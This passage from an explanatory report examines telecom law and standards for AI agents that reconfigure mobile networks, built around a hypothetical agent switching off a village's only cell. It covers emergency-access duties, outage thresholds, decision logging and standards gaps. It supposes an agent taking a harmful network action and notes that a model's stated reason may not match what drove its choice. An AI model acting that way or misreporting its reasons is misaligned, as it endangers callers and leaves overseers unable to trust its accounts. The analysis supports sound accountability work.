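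A separate condition, quoted in ISPreview's *Ofcom Probe BT and Three UK Over Outages of Mobile Calling* (2025), requires the "fullest possible availability" of public communications services and "uninterrupted access to emergency organisations". An agent that removes a village's only coverage puts that access at risk. The operator's defence would depend on whether it had taken reasonable precautions, such as a rule protecting essential cells.

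The EU's NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, requires operators to manage risks to their networks, including risks from suppliers, and makes senior management responsible for overseeing this. After a significant incident, operators must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours. The EU's communications code requires countries to ensure that voice providers maintain access to the emergency services.

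In the US, mobile operators must pass on 911 calls, and the FCC's general rule requires them to report large outages. At the time of AT&T's outage in 2024, the usual threshold for a mobile network was at least 30 minutes and at least 900,000 user-minutes. A 40-minute outage would have met that threshold only if it affected at least 22,500 users, far more than live in a village. An operator could therefore have failed to pass on villagers' 911 calls for 40 minutes without the FCC learning of it.

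Australian operators must carry emergency calls and, after a major outage, check on people whose calls failed. When Telstra's network failed in July 2026, the company carried out welfare checks for more than 600 unsuccessful calls, according to SBS News' *Revealed* (2026). External investigators later found eight more. Telstra said it had found no harm to the callers.

| Outage | Regulator's response | Latest known status |
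|---|---|---|
| BT's emergency call service, June 2023 | Ofcom investigated | Ofcom ruled against BT in July 2024 and fined it £17.5 million |
| AT&T, February 2024 | The FCC's safety bureau referred the case for enforcement | No known outcome |
| Three, June 2025 | Ofcom opened an investigation in December 2025 | Open in June 2026 |
| BT's EE network, July 2025 | Ofcom opened an investigation in December 2025 | Open in August 2026 |
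| Optus, September 2025 | ACMA took the company to court | No known judgment |
| Telstra, July 2026 | ACMA is investigating, with possible fines of up to A$30 million | Ongoing in September 2026 |

The closed British case is covered in Ofcom's *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023). Ofcom's newer case against BT, *Investigation into BT following voice service interconnect outages* (2025), concerns what the company called a software issue, which disrupted calls between EE and other networks for two days. It cites the same security provisions as the Three case. If Ofcom publishes detailed decisions, they could show what precautions it expects before a software change, and the same standard would presumably apply to changes made by an agent.

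The American referral has been less informative. TelecomLead's *FCC Releases Report on February 2024 Nationwide AT&T Wireless Service Outage* reports that the FCC's safety bureau sent the case to the agency's enforcement bureau for potential violations of FCC rules. It isn't clear what happened next, so the outage offers a detailed technical lesson but hasn't set a legal precedent.

None of these telecom duties mentions AI agents, and Ofcom, the FCC and ACMA don't seem to have issued rules specifically for agents that change networks. In Europe, the Commission's draft examples are probably the closest thing to official guidance, and they only help decide whether the AI Act's high-risk duties apply.

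### What an investigator would need

To find out why the agent switched off the village's cell, an investigator would need to reconstruct the decision. A useful record would include:

- the versions of the agent, the model and its instructions, and the permissions the agent had that night
- the measurements, tickets and documents it read, and how old each one was
- the exact command, with the old and new settings
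- every check that ran, its result, and any check that the system skipped
- the reason the agent gave and the result it expected
- other changes to nearby cells around the same time, and what happened to service afterwards

This record could show which mistake was made. If the operator's database didn't list the cell as essential, the data was wrong. If the database did list it and the agent never looked, the vendor may have designed the task badly. If the agent read the entry and still switched off the cell, the model probably made the error, and the vendor should have had a check to stop it.

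The operator has to save the agent's output, because running the model again may not reproduce it, and the model company may have withdrawn the old version before the investigation starts. The agent's stated reason is weaker evidence than its inputs and commands, because a model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match what led to its choice. The investigator should treat the explanation as a claim to check.

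Storing the logs is unlikely to be a problem. GPT-5.5 used under half a million tokens per root-cause task in the CTBench tests. If each of 10,000 weekly changes produced that much text, at about four bytes per token, the logs would take up around 20 gigabytes a week. Most changes to a single cell would need far less. Privacy is a bigger problem. Tickets and call records can identify customers, so the operator would have to restrict who can read the logs.

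The agent must not be able to edit the log of its actions, and the log should survive the outage it records. An operator that stores logs only inside the failed network could lose access to them just when its engineers need them. Log entries need numbers as well as timestamps. During Telstra's outage, clocks across the network showed 2006, so timestamps alone could have put events in the wrong order.

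### What the standards bodies have specified

Industry standards cover only parts of the record of a decision. 3GPP's specification for managing AI describes a way to test a model in a sandbox before deployment. Once the model is running, it can report a confidence score for its decisions. According to Sharma, these reports measure the model's performance, not whether a decision was safe for the network. For example, a model can report with high confidence that a cell has no traffic but have no data showing that a village depends on it.

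The O-RAN Alliance's security group rates manipulated AI outputs as a high-impact threat and recommends monitoring them. But Sharma finds that the group doesn't specify what to monitor, what to do about an unsafe output or how to log decisions for an audit. The Alliance's newer requirements on signed applications and data sources don't fill this gap, because they don't require a record of why an agent chose an action.

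ETSI's work on "zero-touch" management describes networks that detect, predict and repair faults without human intervention. Ameur and colleagues report that both ETSI and TM Forum treat explainability as a prerequisite for autonomous decisions. This principle is sensible, but an operator also needs to know what an adequate explanation contains. TM Forum's autonomy levels describe who makes a decision, but not what evidence must remain afterwards.

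GSMA's *AI Agents and Agentic Protocols for Telecom Networks Whitepaper* (February 2026) identifies similar gaps. According to its summary, most existing agent systems were designed for general software and fall short on reliability, real-time operation and coordination between suppliers. The summary also lists governance and security among the requirements for telecom agents. These requirements can guide future standards, but vendors can't yet test their products against them.

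Sharma argues that no existing telecom standard provides what Article 14 requires for autonomous decisions. He is proposing his own standard, so he has an interest in finding a gap. The gap still looks real, at least for records, because two vendors could follow the current specifications and leave an operator with logs that don't show which agent acted first.

### Is existing law enough?

The case for relying on existing telecom law is that it protects customers from the outcome, whatever caused it. A caller who can't reach an ambulance suffers the same harm whether an engineer or an agent switched off the cell. The operator is responsible either way and can't shift that responsibility to its supplier. Rules written for today's agents could also become outdated quickly, while a duty to take appropriate measures can become stricter as better safeguards appear. People caused the four large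 outages described earlier, so a law aimed only at AI would not have applied to any of them.

However, these duties are vague, and enforcement is slow. An operator deciding today whether its agent may switch off cells without human approval has no official answer to what "appropriate and proportionate" means for that decision. Ofcom's investigations might help, but both were still open about a year after the outages, and an operator may replace its agent several times in that period.

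Reporting thresholds cause another problem because they depend on the size of each outage. If one faulty rule leads an agent to switch off one village cell in each of 50 regions on different nights, every outage may be too small to report, and the regulator would then never see the pattern. The general duties also do not ensure that an operator reporting an outage will say that an agent made the change.

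The first position is stronger on who should be responsible, since the operator chooses the agent, grants its permissions and has the duty to its customers, but the second is stronger on evidence. Regulators could get much of the missing evidence without classing every network agent as high-risk. They could require outage reports to identify changes an agent made without approval, ask for a combined count of smaller failures with the same cause, and set a minimum period for keeping decision records. An operator that already keeps good logs would have little extra work.
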